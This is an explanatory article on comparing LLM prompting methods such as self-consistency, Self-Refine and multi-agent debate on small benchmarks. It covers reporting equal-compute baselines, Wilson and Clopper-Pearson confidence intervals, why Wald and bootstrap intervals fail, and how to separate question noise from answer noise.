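# Comparing LLM prompting methods on small benchmarks: confidence intervals and baselines of equal compute

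## Prompting methods, small benchmarks and the two numbers to report

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. A prompting method is a way to get an answer from the model without retraining it. The simplest method uses one prompt and one reply. More elaborate methods call the model up to ten times per question and have it criticise, rewrite or choose between its drafts.

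Researchers usually judge prompting methods by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of a set of questions with known answers that each method gets right. A method can score higher without being better. The benchmark may have so few questions that chance could produce the gap. The higher-scoring method may also have written several times as much text as the other, and Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that writing more text raises accuracy by itself. A careful author therefore reports the uncertainty in the difference and the number of tokens each method used per question, along with the accuracies.

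### How the methods work

The temperature setting affects every prompting method. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so a second run gives the same or nearly the same answer. At a higher temperature, such as 0.7, it draws at random and sometimes picks a less probable token. It can then reason differently in two runs on the same question and reach different answers.

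Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models do better on arithmetic and commonsense questions if they first write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. The researchers elicited these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Later researchers found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is often enough, and many current models reason this way unprompted. A single chain of thought takes one call to the model, and most papers use it as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

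Plan-and-solve changes only the instruction. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), Wang, Xu and colleagues open the prompt with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then tell the model to carry out the plan. The reasoning still takes one call, though they added a short second call to extract the final answer from the text.

Self-consistency uses more compute because the model writes several independent chains of thought for each question, at a temperature above 0. A program extracts the final answer from each chain and returns the most frequent one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K,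 a benchmark of grade-school word problems, but this took 40 times as many calls as the baseline. The user chooses the number of chains, and therefore the amount of compute. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or option letters.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced *Self-Refine*, in which one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and uses the feedback to revise it. They ran up to four cycles. Each cycle adds two calls after the first draft, so three cycles take seven calls. They found large gains on open-ended writing tasks but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. They attributed the small gain in mathematics to the model's failure to spot its own errors, as ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

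Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator and a memory. The model attempts the task and the evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The compute used therefore depends on how soon an attempt passes. In a test on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer. Someone who doesn't already have the answer has to let the model judge itself.

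Two more methods start from several answers, as self-consistency does. In best-of-N with self-selection, the model writes N candidate solutions, then receives them all in one prompt and selects one as the best. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* and mostly used three copies and two rounds.

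Mirzaei ran all of these methods on the same 150 GSM8K questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and counted every token the model wrote, including critiques and discarded drafts.

| Method, as Mirzaei configured it | Model calls per question | Generated tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 1 | 295 |
| Plan-and-solve | 1 | 328 |
| Self-consistency, 1 to 16 chains | 1 to 16 | 300 to 4,799 |
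| Self-Refine, three cycles | 7 | 1,436 |
| Reflexion, up to three retries, model judges itself | 1 to 10 | 712 |
| Best-of-N, eight candidates | 9 | 2,404 |
| Multi-agent debate, three copies, two rounds | 9 | 2,681 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to compute. Self-Refine uses seven calls but generates about as many tokens as five chains of thought, while best-of-N uses nine calls and generates the equivalent of eight chains. Every method uses more tokens on harder questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same model generated 550 tokens for a single chain and 2,705 for Self-Refine.

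### Why benchmarks are often small

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and some benchmarks have several thousand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that models have largely mastered the large benchmarks, whose tasks are fairly simple, and that researchers and companies increasingly use specialised ones with tens or hundreds of questions per task. Expert labour makes these expensive. CUAD, a benchmark on understanding contracts, has 510 documents, which law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues also analyse a benchmark with only 20 questions, on using software tools, from LangChain, a company that makes software for building on language models.

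Strict selection shrinks a benchmark further. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and that most non-experts got wrong, even though the non-experts were skilled and had unrestricted access to the web.

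Other benchmarks are short because they were written as exams for people. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, has 15 questions. The organisers set two versions a year, so each year provides 30 questions for testing a model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that a single question moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 2.5 points on a 40-question set from another American competition. On a 20-question benchmark, a single question would move accuracy by 5 points.

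Even a large benchmark can have few questions on a particular subtask. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than three. They argue that each subtask needs its own analysis because questions from different subtasks are not like draws from one pool. For a claim that a method helps with geometry, the sample is therefore only the geometry questions, however many others the benchmark contains.

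Finally, researchers often use only some of the available questions. One reason is that a method may make nine calls per question. Du and colleagues tested debate on 100 GSM8K problems. A single answer was right on 77% of them, a majority vote among three copies on 81%, and debate among three copies on 85%. They also tested a debate between ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

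### A benchmark as a sample of questions

People who test a model on thirty exam questions usually want to know how it would do on other questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. A method's true accuracy is its average accuracy over that population, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that average.

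Treating benchmark questions as a random sample is an idealisation. AIME questions are not chosen at random, and GPQA Diamond questions were selected because non-experts got them wrong. The population behind a benchmark is best understood as the questions that the same people might have written and selected in the same way. A score on GPQA Diamond is therefore little evidence of performance on ordinary science questions, and no statistical formula can correct for this.

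Under this idealisation, a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. The standard error measures how far this sampling typically puts an estimate from the true value. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. In Miller's example, a fictional model scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Du and colleagues reported their 77% as 77.0 ± 4.2, and the usual formula gives 4.2 points as one standard error for 77 correct answers out of 100. Other authors use ± for a range about twice as wide, so it helps to check which range a paper reports.

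That wider range is the 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, and by convention the share is usually 95%. Imagine a hundred teams, each of which draws its own fifty questions from the same population, runs the same method and computes a 95% interval. If the procedure works as advertised, about 95 of the hundred intervals will contain the method's true accuracy. (Several procedures exist, and some of them fall short of their 95% when questions are few.)

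The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true accuracy over many repeated samples of questions, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading it as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. One team's interval either contains the true accuracy or misses it. Suppose a team already knows from thousands of earlier questions that its model's accuracy is near 60%, and fifty new questions produce an interval from 65% to 88%. The team then has good reason to put the probability that this interval contains the true accuracy well below 95%. Stating a probability for the true value requires a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with an explicit assumption about which accuracies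 were plausible beforehand.

The misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to researchers and professional statisticians. They found misunderstandings in every group, and people often took a confidence interval for a range of probable values or for a forecast of future results. The misreading usually does little practical harm when comparing prompting methods, because a wide interval means an imprecise measurement on either reading. It does more harm when good earlier evidence suggests a different result, or when an author has run many comparisons and shows the interval from the most favorable one.

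### An invented example

The numbers in the next table are invented. A team has one model and a benchmark of 50 questions, and tries three methods on every question. The first is a single chain of thought. The second is critique-and-revise, in which the model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, much as in Self-Refine. The third is self-consistency, which samples five chains and takes a plain majority vote over their answers.

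| Method (invented data) | Right out of 50 | Accuracy | Generated tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 32 | 64% | 300 |
| Critique-and-revise | 39 | 78% | 1,500 |
| Majority vote over five chains | 38 | 76% | 1,500 |

The token counts are realistic for short word problems. Mirzaei measured about 300 tokens for one chain and 1,374 to 1,784 for Self-Refine, depending on the model.

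Suppose the team had run only the first two methods and announced that critique-and-revise raises accuracy from 64% to 78%. That 14-point gain amounts to seven questions. The team would still need to check whether chance could produce a gap that large, because even two methods with exactly the same true accuracy would rarely get the same score on a given set of fifty questions.

The other doubt is about compute. Critique-and-revise wrote five times as much text as the single chain, enough for five separate attempts at every question, so a simpler method might have done as well with the same number of tokens. The table includes the majority vote to test this. It serves as an equal-compute baseline, a simple method given the same compute as the method under test. It got 38 questions right and critique-and-revise got 39, a difference that could again be due to chance.

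## A confidence interval for one method's accuracy

In the invented example, critique-and-revise got 39 of 50 questions right, or 78%. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 66.5% to 89.5% for its true accuracy. The formula is only slightly off for a score like this one, but it can be badly wrong near 0% or 100%. Several alternatives avoid this problem and take a line or two of code.

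These formulas assume that the method answered each question once and that the questions are independent. Repeated runs and grouped questions need other formulas.

### The textbook interval

Suppose a method with true accuracy θ gets S of a benchmark's N questions right, so its observed accuracy is p = S/N. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, each score has mean θ and variance (average squared distance from θ) θ(1 − θ). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N. The standard error of p is the square root of the result, √(θ(1 − θ)/N).

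By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normally distributed quantity lands within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. In 95% of samples, then, p is within 1.96 standard errors of θ, which also means that θ is within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows θ, so the formula puts p in its place:

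p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 39 right out of 50, the accuracy p is 0.78, so p(1 − p) is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0586, or 5.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 11.5 points, so the 95% Wald interval runs from 66.5% to 89.5%.

### How the Wald interval fails

The derivation treats the distribution of p as normal and computes the standard error from the observed accuracy instead of the true one. Both approximations get worse when there are few questions or when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

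The interval fails most clearly when a method answers every question correctly. Then p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. But a method with a true accuracy of 90% gets 20 questions out of 20 right about one time in eight. The interval also has zero width when a method gets every question wrong, running from 0% to 0%.

With one to three mistakes on 20 or 50 questions, the interval has some width again, but its upper limit is above 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% still leaves its lower limit too high. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and upper limits above 100% in real results, on LangChain's 20-question benchmark and on the 15 questions of one 2025 AIME exam.

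A third, less visible failure is that the Wald interval's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, falls short of 95%. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of right answers, so the coverage for a given true accuracy can be calculated exactly. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 78%, the interval contains 78% whenever the method gets between 33 and 43 right, which happens 92.8% of the time, slightly below 95%. With a true accuracy of 98%, the coverage is only 64%, because the method gets all 50 questions right in 36% of samples and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%.

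Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that the rules textbooks often give for when the Wald interval is safe, such as at least five or ten successes and as many failures, "cannot be trusted". They call the interval's coverage chaotic because it does not improve steadily as the sample grows. An online note, *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, repeats one of their examples: at a true accuracy of 20%, the interval has better coverage with 30 questions than with 98. Coverage jumps because the number of right answers must be whole. A small change in N or θ can make the interval for one possible score stop containing θ, and coverage then loses all of that score's probability.

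### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval corrects the second approximation. It contains every value of θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated as if that value were the true one. If θ were 65%, the standard error on 50 questions would be 6.7 points, so scores up to 13.2 points away would be compatible with it. The observed score of 78% is 13 points away, so the interval includes 65%. If θ were 89%, the standard error would be only 4.4 points, which allows a distance of 8.7 points. The observed score is 11 points away, so the Wilson interval excludes 89%, although the Wald interval includes it.

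The limits are the values of θ at which the distance is exactly 1.96 standard errors. They solve the quadratic equation (p − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/N, where z is 1.96:

[ p + z²/(2N) ± (z/(2N)) × √(4Np(1 − p) + z²) ] / (1 + z²/N)

With 39 right out of 50, z² is 3.84 and the steps are:

- p + z²/(2N) = 0.78 + 0.0384 = 0.8184
- (z/(2N)) × √(4Np(1 − p) + z²) = 0.0196 × √38.16 = 0.1211
- 1 + z²/N = 1.0768

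Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 76.0% ± 11.2 points, or 64.8% to 87.2%. The centre is the accuracy the method would have if it had answered 3.84 extra questions and got half of them right. This shift towards 50% keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and gives the interval some width even after a perfect score. The Wilson interval still relies on the normal approximation, so its coverage is close to 95% on average but somewhat lower at some accuracies.

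The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a method would have exactly a 2.5% chance of getting 39 or more right. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 39 or fewer right is 2.5%. Software finds both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(S, N − S + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(S + 1, N − S). For 39 out of 50 they are 64.0% and 88.5%. (With no right answers the lower limit is 0%, and with no wrong answers the upper limit is 100%.)

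Clopper-Pearson is the only one of these intervals that guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy and every number of questions. Because the number of correct answers is always whole, its coverage usually cannot be exactly 95%, so the interval is usually wider than necessary.

The uniform-prior Beta interval is a Bayesian credible interval that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After S correct answers out of N, the distribution of plausible accuracies is Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. For 39 correct out of 50, that is 64.7% to 87.2%. The interval's coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but it can be higher or lower at any particular accuracy. The Beta interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data.

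| 95% interval | 39 of 50 right | 49 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 66.5% to 89.5% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64.8% to 87.2% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 64.0% to 88.5% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 64.7% to 87.2% | 89.6% to 99.5% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

For 39 correct answers out of 50, the choice of formula moves each limit by no more than 2.5 points, while every interval is at least 22 points wide. The size of the benchmark therefore matters far more here than the formula. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the Wald interval. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) reports that this is typical except near 0% and 100%, so the Wald interval is often both wider and less reliable.

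The other two methods in the example have Wilson intervals of 50.1% to 75.9% (single chain, 32 right) and 62.6% to 85.7% (majority vote, 38 right). Each interval describes only one method, so a claim that one method beats another requires an interval for the difference in accuracy.

### A real score near the ceiling

The 49 out of 50 in the table comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Most would take a world expert about a day or less, and a program can check each answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web search and the ability to run code, and 46 without web search.

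The paper reports the score of 49 out of 50 as an accuracy of 98% and gives no interval. The Wald formula gives a 95% interval of 94.1% to 101.9%, whose upper limit is impossible. Wilson's formula gives 89.5% to 99.6%. The lower limits matter more to a physicist who wants to rely on the model. The Wald interval excludes a failure rate of one problem in ten, but the data don't quite rule it out. A model that solved 90% of such problems would still get 49 or 50 right about 3% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out on each side. For the score of 46, the Wilson interval is 81.2% to 96.8%.

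These intervals account only for chance in which problems were included, not for variation between runs or mistakes in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once on each version of the test and warn that a second run could give a different score. They also initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but corrected the marks after the experts who had contributed those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions. On a 50-question benchmark, each such correction changes the score by two percentage points.

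### How the intervals perform in simulations

Nobody knows the true accuracy on real benchmarks, so researchers have to check coverage on simulated data. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this whole experiment of 80,000 sets five times. For each set, they computed intervals by several methods and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy.

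Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Both the Wald interval and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The researchers recommend either Wilson or Beta.

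The test favoured the Beta interval because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that this interval assumes. They therefore repeated it with accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Beta intervals were then too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank as the number of questions grew. The Wilson interval assumes no such distribution, so its good result is easier to trust.

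Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a harder test with 12 fixed true accuracies, from 2% to 98%, and 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of accuracy and sample size. The next table shows the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over the 12 accuracies. The last column shows the lowest coverage at any single accuracy and sample size.

| 95% interval | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Worst case |
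|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

Coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals averaged 98.6% with 15 questions and 97.5% with 50, and never fell below 95.0%. The intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average.

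Coverage falls to 16.6% in the worst case because the Wald and bootstrap intervals shrink to a point at 0% when a method gets every question wrong. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 2%, this happens 82% of the time. The intervals then exclude the true accuracy, so their coverage is at most 18%.

Seven of Arawjo's 12 accuracies are within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval is least accurate, so the averages for Wald and the bootstrap are worse than most users would see. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true accuracy. In this test, the Wald interval had 84.9% coverage with 15 questions, 92.9% with 50 and 94.9% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 95.6% and 96.2% at every size. The Wald interval's undercoverage is therefore modest on a typical benchmark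 of 50 questions, but the Wilson interval avoids it without any drawback.

Arawjo recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores and has built it into evalstats, a free Python package that picks a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. The Jeffreys interval did about equally well. It is similar to the Beta interval but starts from a slightly different assumption, which gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%. In 2001, Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples.

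### Small and large benchmarks

These results are compatible with Miller's advice to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem and report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because Miller's argument is for evaluations with "a large number of questions". Two of the three benchmarks in Miller's main example have 2,500 and 5,000 questions. At that size, the choice between Wald and Wilson intervals hardly matters. For Miller's fictional score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, their limits differ by about 0.01 percentage points.

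Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem works well with thousands of questions. They still recommend dropping it, because better intervals are as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks, and because nobody can say in advance how many questions the Wald formula needs. They deliberately avoid naming a cut-off, since it depends on the circumstances. For example, the exact coverages above show that with 50 questions, the Wald interval has close to its nominal coverage for a method whose true accuracy is 78%, but misses the true accuracy a third of the time for a method at 98%.

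For a single score on a small benchmark, the Wilson interval is a sensible default. Clopper-Pearson suits cases where too narrow an interval would be harmful, such as a safety claim based on a few dozen tests. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both with its `binomtest` function, where Clopper-Pearson is labeled "exact".

### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is popular because it seems to need no formula. To make a percentile bootstrap interval, a program draws 50 results at random from the 50 observed ones, with replacement, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It computes the accuracy of this sample, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these accuracies.

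For right-or-wrong scores, the bootstrap adds no information beyond the score itself. If 39 of the 50 results are right, each draw has a 78% chance of being right, so the number of right answers in a resample follows the binomial distribution for 50 questions and a true accuracy of 78%. The bootstrap simulates this known distribution, using the observed accuracy in place of the true one, as the Wald formula does. That is why the two methods have nearly the same coverage in Arawjo's table. With enough resamples, the bootstrap interval for 39 out of 50 settles at 66% to 88%.

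The substitution causes the most trouble when accuracy is near 100%. If all the observed results are correct, every resample is too, and the interval has zero width. With 49 correct out of 50, the bootstrap interval is 94% to 100%. The resamples are drawn as if the method gets only one question in 50 wrong, and at that error rate a score below 94% is rare. A method with a true accuracy of 90% could also have scored 49, and its scores vary much more from sample to sample, but the bootstrap never simulates such a method. Taking more resamples only reproduces the same wrong distribution more precisely. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 per interval, and coverage was still too low.

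More elaborate versions of the bootstrap also have low coverage when there are few questions. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 questions, a version that corrects for bias and skew had 67.8% coverage, and one that rescales each resample by its own standard error had 59.8%. A version that adds a little noise to the data had 72.2% coverage with 15 questions and 94.2% with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions.

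The job site Indeed defended the bootstrap on its engineering blog in July 2026. In its simulations of a model with 70% accuracy, the bootstrap had 95.2% coverage with 100 test cases, 96.0% with 200 and 95.2% with 400. The normal approximation did as well for accuracy, and Indeed preferred the bootstrap mainly because the same procedure also works for other measures, such as average cost or response time. That is no advantage for a plain share of right answers, for which an exact distribution is available. Indeed's coverage results are compatible with Arawjo's, because Indeed tested no sample smaller than 100 and no accuracy near 100%.

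## Where the variation in a score comes from

The single chain of thought in the invented example got 32 of 50 questions right. On another 50 questions of the same kind, it might have got 29 or 36. It might also have got 30 or 34 if the team had run it again on the same questions. Question noise is the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Answer noise is the variation that comes from the model answering the same question differently on another run. Some papers call them data noise and prediction noise.

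### Splitting the variance

Suppose a method has its own probability pᵢ of getting each question i right. The average of these probabilities over the whole population of questions is the method's true accuracy θ. If the method answers each of N questions once, the law of total variance splits the variance of its score into two parts:

variance of the score = [ variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ] / N

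The first term is question noise, which is large when some questions are much harder than others. The second is answer noise, which is largest for questions the method gets right half the time and zero for questions it always or never gets right.

For right-or-wrong scores, the two terms always add up to θ(1 − θ), the variance behind the intervals for a single score. A Wilson interval from one run therefore covers both kinds of noise, but you can't tell from one run how the total divides between them. For example, two methods could both have a true accuracy of 64%, where one always gets the same 64% of questions right and the rest wrong, and the other has a 64% chance on every question. Both have a standard error of 6.8 points on 50 questions. If they are rerun on the same questions, the first method gets the same score every time, while the second method's scores have a standard deviation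 of 6.8 points.

### When only answer noise matters

The spread of scores across reruns shows how another run on the same questions might turn out. That is enough when only those questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are all public and of important open problems such as P versus NP. A claim that a prompting method improves mathematical reasoning is also about other questions, so its uncertainty has to include question noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

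Published confidence intervals often leave out question noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, whose leaderboard intervals include only variation between reruns of the same tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but no pair is separated when Messing also includes variation between tasks and between the programs that connect the models to the tasks. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

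*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) has the same weakness. It averages eight runs per benchmark and calls its gains statistically reliable because they are much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was below 5 points on AIME. That comparison rules out answer noise as the explanation, but a gain on a few dozen AIME questions could still be specific to those questions.

### Several answers per question

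If the model answers each question K times and the question's score is the share of right answers, only the answer noise shrinks:

variance of the score = [ variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K ] / N

In Miller's example, the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. The sum is 1/4 with one answer per question and (1 + 2/K)/3 times that with K answers. The last column of the table applies this to 50 questions.

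| Answers per question | Variance, relative to one answer | Standard error on 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 67% | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 6 | 44% | 4.7 points |
| No limit | 33% | 4.1 points |

Answering 200 questions once takes about as much compute as answering 50 questions four times, and would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points. New questions are therefore the better use of compute if they exist. Repeated answers are most useful when a benchmark has no more questions, as with a year's AIME.

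Repeated runs can help much less than in Miller's example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. They estimate that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 42% in Miller's example. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer noise to remove. They caution that repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

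Averaging the scores of K answers measures the accuracy of a single answer more precisely, while taking a majority vote over them is a different method with its own accuracy and answer noise. The team in the example would need 20 chains per question to run the five-chain vote four times.

### Why N × K answers are not N × K questions

If a method answers each of 50 questions five times, it is wrong to use all 250 results as the sample size in the Wilson formula, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If a method always gets a question right, its second to fifth answers add no information about how it would do on other questions.

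Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the error. GPT-4.1 produced 495 results on their 99 problems, and pooling these results as if they were independent gave a Wilson interval 8.6 points wide. The interval needed to be 18.2 points wide for accuracy on new problems, but only 4.1 points wide for accuracy on these 99 problems alone. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval contained the true accuracy on new problems in only 60% to 72% of samples, instead of 95%.

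Pooling K answers per question as if they were independent makes the interval for a claim about new questions too narrow by a factor of about √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of a single answer's variance that comes from differences between questions. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.0 for five answers per question.

The correct method is to average the K results for each question first. This gives N scores between 0 and 1, s₁ to s_N, with an overall average s̄:

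standard error = √[ sum of (sᵢ − s̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ]

The 95% interval is s̄ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the same simulations, with 99 questions, this interval contained the true accuracy in 92.7% to 94.9% of samples. With fewer questions, it is slightly safer to use a multiplier from the t distribution, such as 2.01 for 50 questions or 2.05 for 30.

The same scores also give an estimate of how the variance divides:

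- answer variance = average over questions of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) × K/(K − 1)
- question variance = sample variance of the sᵢ, minus the answer variance divided by K

The subtraction matters because the sᵢ still contain some answer noise when K is small. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate. Wang shows that the common shortcut of taking the standard deviation of the K overall scores wastes information. In a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of a correct answer on every question, the shortcut's estimates of the variance were about 500 times as variable as those from question-level results.

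### Why a lower temperature does not help

Answer noise almost disappears at temperature 0, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce it. For example, if a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, its probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it would always get a question right if that probability is above 50% and always get it wrong if it is below. This raises the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from questions and answers at temperature 1. Averaging repeated answers to each question could reduce that total towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but has no effect at temperature 0.

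Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy. If the probabilities in Miller's example are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models and found that changing only the temperature moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, with higher temperatures generally giving better results. Self-consistency cannot work at temperature 0, because the five chains would be nearly identical.

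When the model answers multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, Miller suggests a better way to remove answer noise: score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This does not work for methods that have the model reason before answering.

### Questions that share a passage or template

A model's answers to different questions can also be right or wrong together. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and some mathematics benchmarks fill one template with different numbers. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about it wrong. The usual standard error is calculated as if the answers were independent, so it is too small in these cases.

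The clustered standard error corrects this. For each group of questions, add up the differences between the questions' scores and the overall average, and square the sum. Then:

clustered standard error = √(total of these squares over all groups) / N

Suppose 50 questions come from ten templates with five questions each, and a method gets every question right for eight templates and every question wrong for the other two. Its accuracy is 80%. Each successful template has a sum of 5 × 0.2 = 1, and each failed one has a sum of 5 × (−0.8) = −4. The squares total 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, so the clustered standard error is √40/50, or 12.6 points. The usual formula gives 5.7 points. The clustered figure is the same as for ten independent questions, because the five questions in each template always agree. If scores within groups were unrelated, the two formulas would give about the same result. (With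 as few as ten groups, the clustered standard error is itself only a rough estimate.)

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
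| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

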